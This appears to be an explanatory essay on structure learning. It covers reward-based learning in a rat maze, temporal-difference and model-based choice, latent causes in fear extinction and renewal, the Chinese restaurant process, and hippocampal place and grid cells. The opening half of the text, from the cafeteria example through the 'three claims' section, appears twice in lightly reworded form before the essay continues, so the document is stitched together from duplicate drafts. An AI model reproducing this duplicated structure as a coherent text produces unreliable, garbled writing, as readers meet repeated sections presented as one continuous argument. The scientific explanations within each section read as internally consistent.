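# Structure learning and efficient decision-making: the normative case, artificial agents and predictive maps in the hippocampus

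## What the hypothesis says and the concepts it needs

Structure learning is the use of experience to work out how the parts of a task are related: which situations it contains, which events lead to which, and which options share a cause. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study it. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* (Song, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example. The same caterer runs two cafeterias on a campus, but nobody tells the students. A student who has noticed that the menus always match can find a favourite dish on the menu at cafeteria A and get it at cafeteria B, which is nearer. Other students must check both menus, and they learn nothing about the salad at B from a disappointing one at A.

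The hypothesis behind the example is that brains infer the structure of the tasks they face, and that this lets them choose efficiently. Gershman and Niv (2010), in *Learning latent structure*, offered it as a partial explanation of how animals learn from so few trials. The standard algorithms for learning from reward explain simple laboratory choices well, but with more than a handful of situations and actions, they need thousands of trials to learn what an animal learns in tens or hundreds. Gershman and Niv suggested that animals and people learn faster by exploiting regularities in natural tasks.

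"Efficiently" can mean two things here. A learner has sample efficiency if it chooses well after little experience, and computational efficiency if it chooses well with little calculation at the moment of choice. The student who knows about the caterer gains mostly sample efficiency, since one salad is now evidence about two cafeterias. Improving one kind of efficiency often reduces the other, as a small maze can illustrate.

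### Learning and choosing in a small maze

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can find good actions by trial and error, guided by reward. A maze with five places can illustrate its basic terms. A rat starts in a hall. Turning left leads through a west room to a west box with four food pellets, and turning right leads through an east room to an east box with two. The run ends when the rat has eaten.

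The five places are the states of the task. The actions are the two turns in the hall (everywhere else the rat can only walk on), and the transitions are the moves between states that those actions cause. In a less predictable maze, the same action could lead to different states with different probabilities. The pellets are the rewards. A policy is the rat's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always turn left".

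The value of a state is the total future reward that the rat can expect from there, with later rewards weighted less. Each step into the future multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Food in the present state counts in full. With γ = 0.9, the west box has a value of 4 and the west room a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Values depend on the rat's habits as well as on the maze. For a rat that always turns left, the hall has a value of 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. For a rat that turns left or right at random, with equal probability, the hall has a value of 2.43, because half of its runs end at the smaller meal.

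A model-free learner estimates such values directly from reward and keeps no account of what leads to what. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates with a drive home from work. On leaving the office, the driver expects a trip of 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later, stuck in a jam on the highway, the driver expects another 25. The driver need not reach home before correcting the first estimate. It can move towards 50 straight away, on the strength of the newer prediction. In symbols, after a step from state s to state s′ the learner makes the change

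V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V is the current estimate of value, r is the reward the learner collects on the step, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects on each step. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the earlier estimate. This rule interests neuroscientists largely because the activity of neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, appears to carry a similar error signal.

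To choose in the hall, the rat needs a value for each turn, which the same rule can estimate. For example, a rat might start with every estimate at zero, have a learning rate of 0.5 and turn left on every run.

| After run | Left turn in the hall | West room | West box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| many | 3.24 | 3.6 | 4 |

The effect of the food moves back one state per run, so the left turn gains no value until the rat has eaten twice. With twenty rooms in a row, the delay would be correspondingly longer. Refinements that give credit to several earlier states at once speed this up.

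A model-based learner stores the single-step transitions and the reward in each state, and simulates the consequences of its options when it has to choose. The left turn leads to the west room, the west room leads to the west box, and the box held four pellets, so the left turn is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24. The same calculation gives 1.62 for the right turn, and the learner can work out both values after visiting each part of this maze once.

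The difference is clearest after a change. Suppose the experimenter empties the west box and places the rat inside it, without letting it run through the maze. A model-based rat updates one entry in its stored model, recalculates, and turns right on its next run. A model-free rat still values the left turn at 3.24 and will keep turning left until new errors lower that value. This is a revaluation test, in which the experimenter changes rewards or transitions after learning and checks whether choices adjust without further practice.

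Model-based choice is more flexible than model-free choice but requires more calculation. A maze with two possible turns at each of ten successive junctions has 1,024 routes. A model-based learner that simulates all of them repeats the simulation at every choice, while a model-free learner compares two stored numbers.

### Where the states come from

Both kinds of learner were given the maze already divided into a hall, two rooms and two boxes, so neither had to work out which distinctions mattered. Gershman and Niv point out that model-based and model-free methods both assume the learner is given its states and actions. Learners are seldom given these outside the laboratory. An animal that has to escape a predator must learn the value of running left or hiding in a bush, and would waste time learning the value of scratching its nose.

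Suppose the experimenter swaps the contents of the two boxes on half of the days, chosen at random, and nothing in the maze marks those days. A learner whose only states are the five places, and which averages over all its runs, will come to expect three pellets in each box, so it will have no reason to prefer either turn. Planning does not help, because the stored rewards are averages over two different situations. A high learning rate would help somewhat, but the rat would have to relearn its values after every swap.

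A learner can also distinguish between the two kinds of day. The kind of day is a latent state, meaning that it affects what happens next but the rat cannot tell it from the present stimulus. One meal is enough to reveal it. If the west box holds two pellets this morning, the rat should turn right for the rest of the day. Over ten runs a day, a rat that makes this distinction collects 39 pellets on average, compared with 30 for a rat that does not.

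Sometimes the missing information is in the recent past. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* describes an agent that crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite corner. There it earns a reward if it has passed a certain cue on the way, and a punishment otherwise. No single value can be right for a square near the end, since the same square leads to reward on one crossing and punishment on another. Simple temporal-difference learning over locations therefore fails, but it would succeed if each state combined the location with a record of the cue.

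Structure learning fills this gap by inferring the states themselves, how they lead to one another, and which causes their rewards share. A model-based rat that learns its transitions by exploring has therefore learned part of the task structure, even if it was given the list of places. One way to learn structure is Bayesian inference, which weighs candidate structures by how well they account for past experience. The best set of states depends on the purpose. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* treats a state representation as a compact description of an environment's causal structure for a particular task, so one building may need several. In an example from the review *Naturalistic reinforcement learning*, one visitor can represent a museum as a map of rooms and another as a map of artists.

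### The cognitive map and the cells that suggested it

The word "map" in this sense goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied rats in mazes. Many of his contemporaries held that learning strengthens links between stimuli and responses, but some results fitted that view badly. In an experiment that Hugh Blodgett published in 1929, rats that wandered a maze without food seemed to learn little, but once food appeared in the goal box they rapidly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the maze before the food appeared. Tolman concluded in 1948 that "something like a field map of the environment gets established" in the brain. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, calls the phrase unfortunate because it suggests a flat sheet in the head. Researchers now use "map" more abstractly, to mean a pattern of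 neural activity that corresponds to the world closely enough for the brain to draw conclusions from it, such as the shortest path between two points.

Researchers looking for the map soon focused on the hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the outer cortex on each side of the brain. People with damage to it and the surrounding cortex have profound amnesia for later events and lose some earlier memories. *From A to Z* recounts that they also have trouble finding their way, remembering where objects were and picturing imagined scenes, and that rats with similar damage navigate poorly. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the hippocampus is part of a network that works as a cognitive map. Such a map would locate the animal relative to other things, let it take shortcuts and detours it had never tried, and in people provide the framework for memories of particular events.

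Their proposal rested on place cells. In 1971 O'Keefe recorded from single neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats and found cells that fired whenever the animal was at a certain spot in a room, with different cells for different spots. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014), which announced a prize for this work, adds that brain imaging and recordings from surgical patients suggest people have such cells too. According to Jeffery, a place cell keeps its preferred spot when the rat faces another way, when landmarks disappear and when the lighting changes, so it is more than a simple visual detector. In a different environment it may fall silent or fire somewhere else, so it takes a whole population of cells to identify a place. *Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* points out that Tolman's map was supposed to guide behaviour towards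 goals, whereas place-related firing by itself only indicates where the animal is.

May-Britt and Edvard Moser discovered grid cells in 2005 while studying the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The Nobel Assembly likened the cells to a coordinate system. The regular spacing seems to come from path integration, in which the brain updates its estimate of the animal's position by keeping track of its movements. However, the grid can deform. When experimenters stretched a box by moving its walls, the firing fields of both grid cells and place cells moved only about half as far as the walls, apparently a compromise between the walls and the animal's own sense of how far it had gone. Jeffery concludes from results like these that the cognitive map is a mosaic of fragments,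 only some of which preserve distances.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The idea that brains learn structure in order to choose well combines three claims: that structure learning is useful, that brains do it, and that the hippocampus does it by storing predictions. Any of them could be false without making the others false. This is easy to miss when drawing conclusions from how rats learn mazes and what their hippocampal cells do.

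Whether structure learning is useful depends on the task and the learner, and we can study it without animals. We can use mathematics or simulation to compare a learner that infers the structure with one that does not, counting the trials or calculations each needs. The count should include those used to find the structure. My example rat, with its 39 pellets, looks so successful partly because I assumed it already knew there were two kinds of day.

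## What the hypothesis says and the concepts it needs

Structure learning is the use of experience to learn which situations a task contains, which events lead to which, and which options share a cause. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists study it. *Minimal cross-trial generalization in learning the representation of an odor-guided choice task* (Song, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives an everyday example. The same caterer runs both cafeterias on a campus, but nobody tells the students. A student who has noticed that the menus always match can see a favourite dish on the menu at cafeteria A and get it at cafeteria B, which is nearer. A student who has not noticed must check both menus, and learns nothing about the salad at B from a disappointing salad at A.

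The hypothesis behind the example is that brains infer the structure of the tasks they face and choose efficiently because they do. The standard algorithms for learning from reward explain simple laboratory choices well, but with more than a handful of situations and actions, they need thousands of trials to learn what an animal learns in tens or hundreds. In *Learning latent structure*, Gershman and Niv (2010) offered the hypothesis as a partial explanation for this gap, suggesting that animals and people learn faster by exploiting regularities in natural tasks.

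"Efficiently" can mean two things here. A learner has sample efficiency if it chooses well after little experience, and computational efficiency if it chooses well with little calculation at the moment of choice. The student who knows about the caterer gains mostly sample efficiency, since trying one salad now gives information about two cafeterias. Improving one kind of efficiency often reduces the other, as a small maze can show.

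### Learning and choosing in a small maze

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can find good actions by trial and error, guided by reward. A maze with five places can illustrate its basic terms. A rat starts in a hall. If it turns left, it reaches a west room and then a west box with four food pellets. If it turns right, it reaches an east room and then an east box with two pellets. The run ends when the rat has eaten.

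The five places are the states of the task. The actions are the two turns in the hall (everywhere else the rat can only walk on), and the transitions are the steps between states that those actions cause. In a less predictable maze, transitions could be probabilistic. The pellets are the rewards. A policy is the rule the rat uses to pick an action in each state, such as "always turn left".

The value of a state is the total future reward that the rat can expect from there, with later rewards weighted less. Food in the present state counts in full, and each further step into the future multiplies a reward by the discount factor, γ, which lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the west box has a value of 4 and the west room a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Values depend on the animal's habits as well as on the maze. For a rat that always turns left, the hall has a value of 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. For a rat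 that is equally likely to turn left or right, the hall is worth only 2.43, because half of its runs end at the smaller meal.

A model-free learner estimates such values directly from reward and keeps no account of what leads to what. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, which the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates with a drive home from work. On leaving the office, the driver expects a trip of 30 minutes. Twenty-five minutes later, stuck in a jam on the highway, the driver expects another 25. The driver need not reach home before correcting the first estimate. It can move towards 50 straight away, on the strength of the newer prediction. In symbols, after a step from state s to state s′ the learner makes the change

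V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V is the current estimate of value, r is the reward the learner receives on this step, and α is the learning rate, the fraction of the error that the learner corrects in one step. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the earlier estimate. Neuroscientists are interested in this rule largely because of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The activity of dopamine neurons appears to carry this kind of error signal.

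To choose which way to turn in the hall, the rat needs a value for each turn, which it can learn with the same rule. For example, a rat might start with every estimate at zero, have a learning rate of 0.5 and turn left on every run.

| After run | Left turn in the hall | West room | West box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| many | 3.24 | 3.6 | 4 |

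The effect of the food moves back one state per run, so the rat has eaten twice before the left turn gains any value. With twenty rooms in a row, the delay would be proportionally longer. Refinements that give credit to several earlier states at once speed this up.

A model-based learner stores the single-step transitions and the reward in each state, and simulates the consequences of its options when it has to choose. The left turn leads to the west room, which leads to the west box, and the box held four pellets, so the turn is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24. The same calculation gives 1.62 for the right turn. The learner can work out both values after visiting each part of this maze once.

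A revaluation test shows the difference most clearly. The experimenter changes rewards or transitions after learning and checks whether choices adjust without further practice. Suppose the experimenter empties the west box and places the rat directly inside it, without a run through the maze. A model-based rat updates the reward it has stored for that box, recalculates the value of each turn and turns right on its next run. A model-free rat still assigns a value of 3.24 to the left turn, so it keeps turning left until new prediction errors have lowered that value enough.

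Model-based choice is flexible but requires more calculation than model-free choice. A maze with two possible turns at each of ten successive junctions has 1,024 routes. A model-based learner that simulates every route repeats the simulation at each choice, while a model-free learner compares two stored numbers.

### Where the states come from

The maze was already divided into a hall, two rooms and two boxes, so neither kind of learner had to work out which distinctions mattered. Gershman and Niv point out that model-based and model-free methods both assume the learner is given its states and actions. Learners are seldom given these outside the laboratory. An animal that has to escape a predator must learn the value of running left or hiding in a bush, and would waste time learning the value of scratching its nose.

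Suppose the experimenter swaps the contents of the two boxes on a random half of the days, and nothing in the maze shows which kind of day it is. A learner that has only the five places as its states, and averages over all its runs, will come to expect three pellets in each box, so it has no reason to prefer either turn. Planning does not help, because the stored rewards are averages over the two situations. A high learning rate would help somewhat, but the learner would still have to relearn its values after every swap.

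A rat can also learn to distinguish between the two kinds of day. The kind of day is a latent state, meaning that it affects what happens next but the rat cannot identify it from the present stimulus. One meal is enough to reveal it. If the west box holds two pellets this morning, the rat should turn right for the rest of the day. Over ten runs a day, a rat that makes this distinction collects 39 pellets on average, compared with 30 for a rat that does not.

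Sometimes the missing information is in the recent past. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* describes an agent that crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one, where it receives a reward if it passed a certain cue on the way and a punishment if it did not. Simple temporal-difference learning over locations fails on this task because the same square near the end can lead to reward on one crossing and punishment on another, so no single value is right for it. The method would succeed if each state combined the location with a record of whether the agent had passed the cue.

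Structure learning fills this gap by inferring the states, how they lead to one another, and which causes their rewards share. A model-based rat that learns its transitions by exploring has therefore learned part of the task structure, even if it was given the list of places. One method is Bayesian inference, which weighs candidate structures by how well they account for past experience. The best set of states depends on the purpose. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* treats a state representation as a compact description of an environment's causal structure for a particular task, so one building may need several representations. The review *Naturalistic reinforcement learning* gives the example of a museum, which one visitor can represent as a map of rooms and another as a map of artists.

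### The cognitive map and the cells that suggested it

The word "map" in this sense goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who adopted it in the 1940s after experiments on rats in mazes. Some results did not fit the view, held by many of his contemporaries, that learning strengthens links between stimuli and responses. In an experiment that Hugh Blodgett published in 1929, rats wandered a maze without food and seemed to learn little, but once food appeared in the goal box they rapidly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the maze before there was any food in it. Tolman concluded that "something like a field map of the environment gets established" in the brain. Jeffery (2024), in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, calls the phrase unfortunate because it suggests a flat sheet in the head. Researchers now use "map" more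 abstractly, to mean a pattern of neural activity that corresponds to the world closely enough for the brain to draw conclusions from it, such as the shortest path between two points.

Researchers searching for the map soon focused on the hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the outer cortex on each side of the brain. People with damage to it and the surrounding cortex have profound amnesia for later events and lose some memories of earlier ones. *From A to Z* reports that they also have trouble finding their way, remembering where objects were and imagining scenes, and that rats with similar damage navigate poorly. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed that the hippocampus is part of a network that works as a cognitive map. Such a map would represent where the animal is relative to other things, let it take shortcuts and detours it had never tried, and, in people, provide the framework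 for memories of particular events.

Their proposal rested on place cells. In 1971 O'Keefe recorded from single neurons in the hippocampus of freely moving rats and found cells that fired whenever the animal was at a certain spot in a room, with different cells for different spots. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014), which announced a prize for this work, cites evidence from brain imaging and studies of neurosurgery patients that people have such cells too. According to Jeffery, a place cell keeps its preferred spot when the rat faces another way, when landmarks disappear and when the lighting changes, so it is more than a visual detector. In a different environment it may fall silent or fire somewhere else, and identifying a place therefore takes a population of cells. *Complementary Roles of Hippocampus and Medial Entorhinal Cortex in Episodic Memory* notes that Tolman meant the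 map to guide behaviour towards goals, whereas place-related firing by itself only indicates where the animal is.

May-Britt and Edvard Moser discovered grid cells in 2005 while studying the entorhinal cortex, one of the main sources of input to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. The Nobel Assembly likened the cells to a coordinate system. The regular spacing seems to come from path integration, in which the brain updates the animal's position by tracking its movements. But the grid can deform. When experimenters stretched a box by moving its walls, the firing fields of both grid cells and place cells moved in the same direction but only about half as far, apparently a compromise between the walls and the animal's own sense of how far it had gone. Jeffery concludes from a wide range of such recordings that the cognitive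 map is a mosaic of fragments, only some of which preserve distances.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The hypothesis that brains learn structure in order to choose well combines three claims: structure learning is useful, brains do it, and the hippocampus does it by storing predictions. Any one of them could be false whether or not the others are true, so evidence from a rat learning a maze and from cells in its hippocampus may not support all three.

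Whether inferring structure is useful depends on the task and the learner, so the question can be answered with mathematics or simulation, without animals. This means comparing a learner that infers the structure with one that does not, and counting the trials or calculations each needs. The count should include those needed to find the structure in the first place. The rat with 39 pellets looks so successful partly because it started out knowing that there are two kinds of day.

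Good performance is weak evidence that brains learn structure. Better evidence is a choice that a learner without the structure would not make, as with the student who walks confidently to a cafeteria without having read its menu. Song and colleagues looked for such choices in 22 rats. Each rat smelled one of three odours and then went to one of two wells for sugar water. One odour meant that only the left well would give a reward, another that only the right well would, and the third left the choice open. In every block of trials, one well offered a larger or quicker reward, and which well was better did not depend on the odour. A rat could therefore use what it learned on a forced visit to a well in its next free choice.

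Most of the rats showed no detectable sign of pooling what they learned from forced and free trials. The number of rewarded forced trials since a rat's last poor free choice did not predict whether its next free choice would be a good one. A learning model with separate values for each odour fitted the choices far better than one that pooled the two kinds of trial, and the pooled model fitted better for only one rat. The rats still performed respectably, and their average learning curves alone might have suggested that they had learned the full structure of the task. In simulations, pooling sped up learning after each change of block but raised the total reward by only about 5%, which suggests why the rats could do well without it. Song and colleagues add that the more compact representation may be harder for a rat to form, in which case ignoring it could be a sensible use of limited resources.

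The claim about the hippocampus is the most specific, since it specifies both a part of the brain and a format. In its usual version, the stored predictions are a successor representation, a tally for each state of how often the animal can expect to visit every other state, with later visits counting for less. Evidence for it has to distinguish a code for expected places from a code for the present place. In the maze, the two boxes are equally far from the hall, so a map of distances would link the hall equally to both. If a rat always turns left, stored predictions would link the hall more closely to the box on the left, and the difference should fade if the rat changes its habit. Recordings showing this would not establish whether the rat uses the predictions when it chooses. To test that, experimenters have to interfere with the hippocampus and find that this impairs choices that depend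 on prediction in particular, because a rat that had merely lost track of where it was would also choose badly.

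## How a learner can infer the structure of a task

A rat that does not know in advance that the maze has two kinds of day must find out from experience, and Bayesian inference is the usual standard for how well it could do so. The learner starts with a set of candidate structures and gives each a prior, its probability before any data. It then works out how probable its experience would be if each candidate were true, which is the likelihood. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each structure in the light of the data. For a structure S and data D,

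P(S | D) = P(D | S) P(S) / Σ P(D | S′) P(S′)

where the sum runs over all the candidates S′.

P(D | S), the probability of the data given a structure, is awkward to calculate because the structure can leave parameters unknown. For example, "one cause produces all the shocks" does not specify how often that cause produces them. A Bayesian learner therefore averages the likelihood over every possible shock rate, weighting each rate by how plausible it was before the data were seen, rather than using only the rate that fits best.

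### One cause or two

In Gershman and Niv's example from fear conditioning, a rat hears 20 tones, each followed by a shock, and then 20 tones without shocks. Experimenters call the first block acquisition and the second extinction. In classical learning theory, the rat learns how well the tone predicts the shock. Gershman and Niv suggest that the rat instead treats the tone and the shock as effects of a shared latent cause, here the phase of the experiment.

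Suppose the rat considers two structures. Either one cause with a fixed shock rate produces the shocks in all 40 trials, or each block has its own cause with its own rate. To simplify the calculation, suppose also that the surroundings change between the blocks, so the rat knows where the boundary is and only has to decide whether the cause changes there. The rat starts out treating every shock rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

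With two causes, we can calculate the probability of the sequence one trial at a time. Under a uniform prior, a learner that has received n shocks in n trials assigns a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) to a shock on the next trial. The probability of 20 shocks in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 20/21 = 1/21. By symmetry, the second block has the same probability, so the probability of the whole sequence is (1/21)², or about 2.3 × 10⁻³.

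With one cause, 20 shocks make the learner nearly certain of another, so the first tone without a shock has a probability of only 1/22. Averaging over all possible rates p gives the full sequence a probability of

∫ p²⁰(1 − p)²⁰ dp = 1/(41 · C(40,20)) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹³

where C(40,20), about 138 billion, is the number of ways to place 20 shocks among 40 trials. If the two structures started level, two causes are now about 13 billion times more probable. The known boundary is not doing the work. A rat that had to spread its belief evenly over the 39 places where a change could fall would lose at most a factor of 39. Nor does the rat need all 40 trials, since the first tone without a shock already favours two causes by 11 to 1, and the third takes the odds past 500 to 1.

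The structures also lead to different predictions. After 40 trials, a rat that believes in one cause expects a shock with probability 1/2 after a tone. A rat that believes in two causes expects a shock with probability 21/22 if the acquisition cause is active and 1/22 if the extinction cause is active. Gershman and Niv propose that the learner uses an inferred structure, such as the most probable one, as the state space for reinforcement learning. Temporal-difference learning then works as before, but with separate values for "tone, shocks on" and "tone, shocks off". The learner ignores anything the structure does not connect to reward or punishment, so it has less to learn.

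### The penalty on needless structure

A learner of this kind does not keep adding causes, even though two causes can always fit the data at least as well as one (their rates can be equal). We can see why by changing the data so that each block contains 10 shocks in 20 trials.

The one-cause probability stays at 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ because it depends only on the total number of shocks. With two causes, each block has probability 1/(21 · C(20,10)), and the product is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The odds are now about 2.7 to 1 in favour of one cause, although the prior did not favour it.

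The difference comes entirely from averaging over possible rates. At the best-fitting rate, which is one half throughout, both structures give the sequence the same probability, 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. With one cause, the learner averages over the possible values of one rate, and enough of them are near one half that the average is 19% of this maximum. With two causes, the learner averages over pairs of rates, and the average is only 7% of the maximum because a smaller share of pairs have both rates near one half. Each structure's probabilities for all possible sequences must sum to one, and the two-cause structure assigns much of that total to sequences in which the blocks differ.

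Statisticians call this the automatic Occam's razor. The penalty is fairly small. After 40 trials, the odds are 2.7 to 1 against the structure with a needless second cause, whereas they were 13 billion to 1 against the structure that lacked a needed one. The size of the penalty also depends on what the learner believed about the parameters beforehand. A rat that had expected every shock rate to be close to one half would hardly penalise the second cause.

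### Why extinguished fear comes back

During extinction a rat gradually stops freezing at the tone, but the fear can return to nearly its old level if the experimenter puts the rat back in the box where it was first shocked (renewal), gives it a shock without a tone (reinstatement) or waits 48 hours (spontaneous recovery). If extinction had erased a single stored association, the fear would not return in these ways.

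With two causes, the rat kept its estimate for acquisition and changed only its belief about which cause was active. Being in the original box or getting an unexpected shock is evidence that the acquisition cause is active again. To explain spontaneous recovery, Gershman and Niv must also assume, following the psychologist Mark Bouton, that animals treat time as part of the context.

Renewal can also be explained without assuming that rats infer latent causes. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022) explain the return of fear with models based on Rescorla and Wagner's, in which an animal adds up the predictions of all the cues present and adjusts them by a shared error. During extinction the tone predicts a shock that never comes, so the surrounding box becomes a safety signal. Its negative prediction cancels the tone's positive one, which leaves no error to correct, and the tone keeps some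 of its old strength. When the tone is played outside that box, nothing cancels its prediction and the fear returns. Both accounts predict this basic result, so a test between them needs finer predictions.

### When the number of causes is unknown

A rat has no reason to consider exactly two structures. Gershman, Blei and Niv (2010), in *Context, Learning, and Extinction*, let the number of causes grow with the data. In their model one latent cause produces everything the animal observes on a trial: the shock or its absence, the tone or its absence, and the box. Learning structure then amounts to sorting trials into groups that share a cause. The prior over groupings is the Chinese restaurant process. After t trials, the probability that the next trial comes from cause k is

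N_k/(t + α) for an old cause, and α/(t + α) for a new one

where N_k is the number of trials already assigned to cause k. The name comes from a picture of customers entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, who tend to join the fuller tables but sometimes start a new one. The concentration parameter α sets how often that happens. At zero, every trial has the same cause, and as α grows without limit every trial gets its own.

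Three trials illustrate the formula. The first trial gets cause 1. With α = 1, the second has the same cause with probability 1/2. If it does, the third also has that cause with probability 2/3, so all three share a cause with probability 1/3. The table gives the other groupings and adds α = 0.1, the smaller value that Gershman and colleagues used in their simulations. The last column shows what happens when the rat hears a tone with a shock in box A on trials 1 and 2, then a tone without a shock in box B on trial 3, and can distinguish three boxes.

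| Grouping of trials | Prior, α = 1 | Prior, α = 0.1 | Posterior, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 33.3% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 apart | 16.7% | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 and 3 together, 2 apart | 16.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 apart | 16.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| All apart | 16.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The correct grouping, in the second row, has more than doubled in probability, but one odd trial is not enough to overcome a strong expectation of few causes. After 20 conditioning trials in box A, it takes four trials in box B for the same calculation to favour giving the box B trials a separate cause over leaving them all under the old one.

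Gershman and colleagues simulated 20 conditioning trials in box A and 50 extinction trials in box B, followed by a test. Simulated fear returned in box A and stayed low in box B. In an unfamiliar box C, the model split most of its belief between the two old causes, so some fear also returned there. Rats show the same pattern.

Young rats, which do not show renewal until they are about 22 days old, are a harder test of the model. Gershman and colleagues set α to zero before that age and to 0.1 after it. If conditioning and extinction both happen before that age, the model assigns all the trials to one cause and shows no renewal, even when tested later. If only conditioning happens early, the model can assign the extinction trials to a new cause, and renewal appears. Experiments found both results. Setting α to zero also reproduces the loss of renewal after one kind of damage to the hippocampus,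 although studies of other kinds of damage found renewal intact.

As its authors point out, the model does not account for when trials happen, so it cannot produce spontaneous recovery. Unlike clone-structured causal graphs, it also cannot learn that one hidden state tends to follow another.

### Grouping contexts by the rule they share

In conditioning, the trials in a group resemble one another, but in other tasks the useful similarity is often less visible. Someone who borrows a friend's phone can usually work it after a few tries, because it follows the rules of a familiar type of phone, whatever its colour. In *Cognitive Control Over Learning*, Collins and Frank (2013) adapted the Chinese restaurant process to group contexts by the rule that applies in them. A rule, which they call a task-set, specifies which action to take in response to each stimulus.

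When the learner meets a new context, the probability that it needs a new rule is proportional to α, and the probability that an old rule applies is proportional to the number of contexts that already use that rule. *Compositional clustering in task structure learning* points out that a rule's popularity therefore depends on how many contexts it has worked in, not on how many trials it has come up on. In that later work, a learner can also group contexts by their rewards separately from grouping them by the effects of its actions.

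Collins and Frank first simulated a task with 16 contexts, three stimuli and six possible actions. Eight of the contexts followed one rule and eight another. A "flat" learner treats each combination of context and stimulus as a separate problem, so it has 48 to solve. The clustering model built 2.16 rules on average and learned faster because learning in one context carried over to others.

That task was designed for clustering, but their experiments with people tested whether learners build rules even when doing so has no immediate benefit. In the first experiment, 33 people learned by trial and error which of four keys to press for each combination of, for example, two colours and two shapes. They could have done this by memorising four answers. Two new colours then appeared with the old shapes. One followed the same rule as an old colour, while the other required a mixture of the two old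 rules.

People learned the reused rule faster. When they made errors with the mixed rule, they tended to press keys that would have been right for the same shape in another colour, as though they were trying out an old rule. A flat learner would show neither effect. Before the new colours appeared, some people's reactions slowed more when the colour changed from one trial to the next, and others' slowed more when the shape changed. The first group, who had presumably organised their rules by colour, benefited more from the reused rule (the correlation was 0.39). In a second experiment, 35 people also learned the reused rule faster, but the pattern of errors was weaker and its main statistical test was not significant.

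### What can replace exact inference

Exact inference requires the learner to consider every grouping of its trials. Three trials have five groupings, 10 have 115,975, and the 40 trials of the conditioning example have about 1.6 × 10³⁵, which is too many for any animal to consider. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of possibilities. Tervo, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2016), in *Toward the neural implementation of structure learning*, recall how the physicist Richard Feynman opened his colleagues' filing cabinets at Los Alamos. The locks had a million possible combinations, but by tinkering with them Feynman found regularities that ruled out most. Tervo and colleagues expect that learners also need a way to search without visiting every possibility.

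One way is sampling. Gershman and colleagues used a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of "particles", each of them one complete grouping of the trials so far. On every trial the algorithm does three things:

1. It resamples the particles, so that those that predicted the last trial well get more copies and poor ones tend to disappear.
2. It assigns the new trial to a cause in each particle, at random, with the probabilities of the Chinese restaurant process.
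3. It reweights each particle by how probable the new observations are under that assignment.

The animal's expectation of shock is then a weighted average over the particles. The simulations used 3,000 particles, enough to come close to the exact answer. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that any other good approximation would have predicted the same behaviour, so the model's fit to the rats' behaviour is not evidence that brains run a particle filter.

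Collins and Frank kept only a single history. Their model assigns each trial to the most probable rule and never revises that assignment. This takes little computation, and it preserved the main patterns they found with a large particle filter, though learning was slower. But the learner cannot use later evidence to reinterpret the past. Gershman and colleagues give the example of someone who comes home to a flooded house and blames the rain, then hears that the day was hot and dry. Water used to put out a fire is now a more likely explanation, but a learner that had kept only the rain hypothesis could not return to it.

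Approximate inference can also weaken Occam's razor, the preference for simpler structures. *Human learning of probability distributions is biased toward moderate structural complexity* found that people perceive structure that is not there. It also cites a proof that one process for adding clusters as observations arrive will create too many, even when all the data come from a single bell curve. The penalty for complexity in the 10-and-10 example comes from exact inference, so a learner that approximates may not apply it.

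A different shortcut is to split a state in two when predictions fail. Redish, Jensen and colleagues (2007), in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal*, combined temporal-difference learning with a process that recognises situations. Their model stores a typical example of each state and creates a new state when an observation matches none of them. A run of disappointing outcomes makes a split more likely. The model explains renewal, but Gershman and colleagues point to a problem with outcomes that exceed expectations. Rats that hear a tone many times with no consequence are later slow to learn that it signals a shock, but less so if they are moved to a different box between the two phases. That suggests the rats formed a new state, which the model should not do when the shocks are worse than expected.

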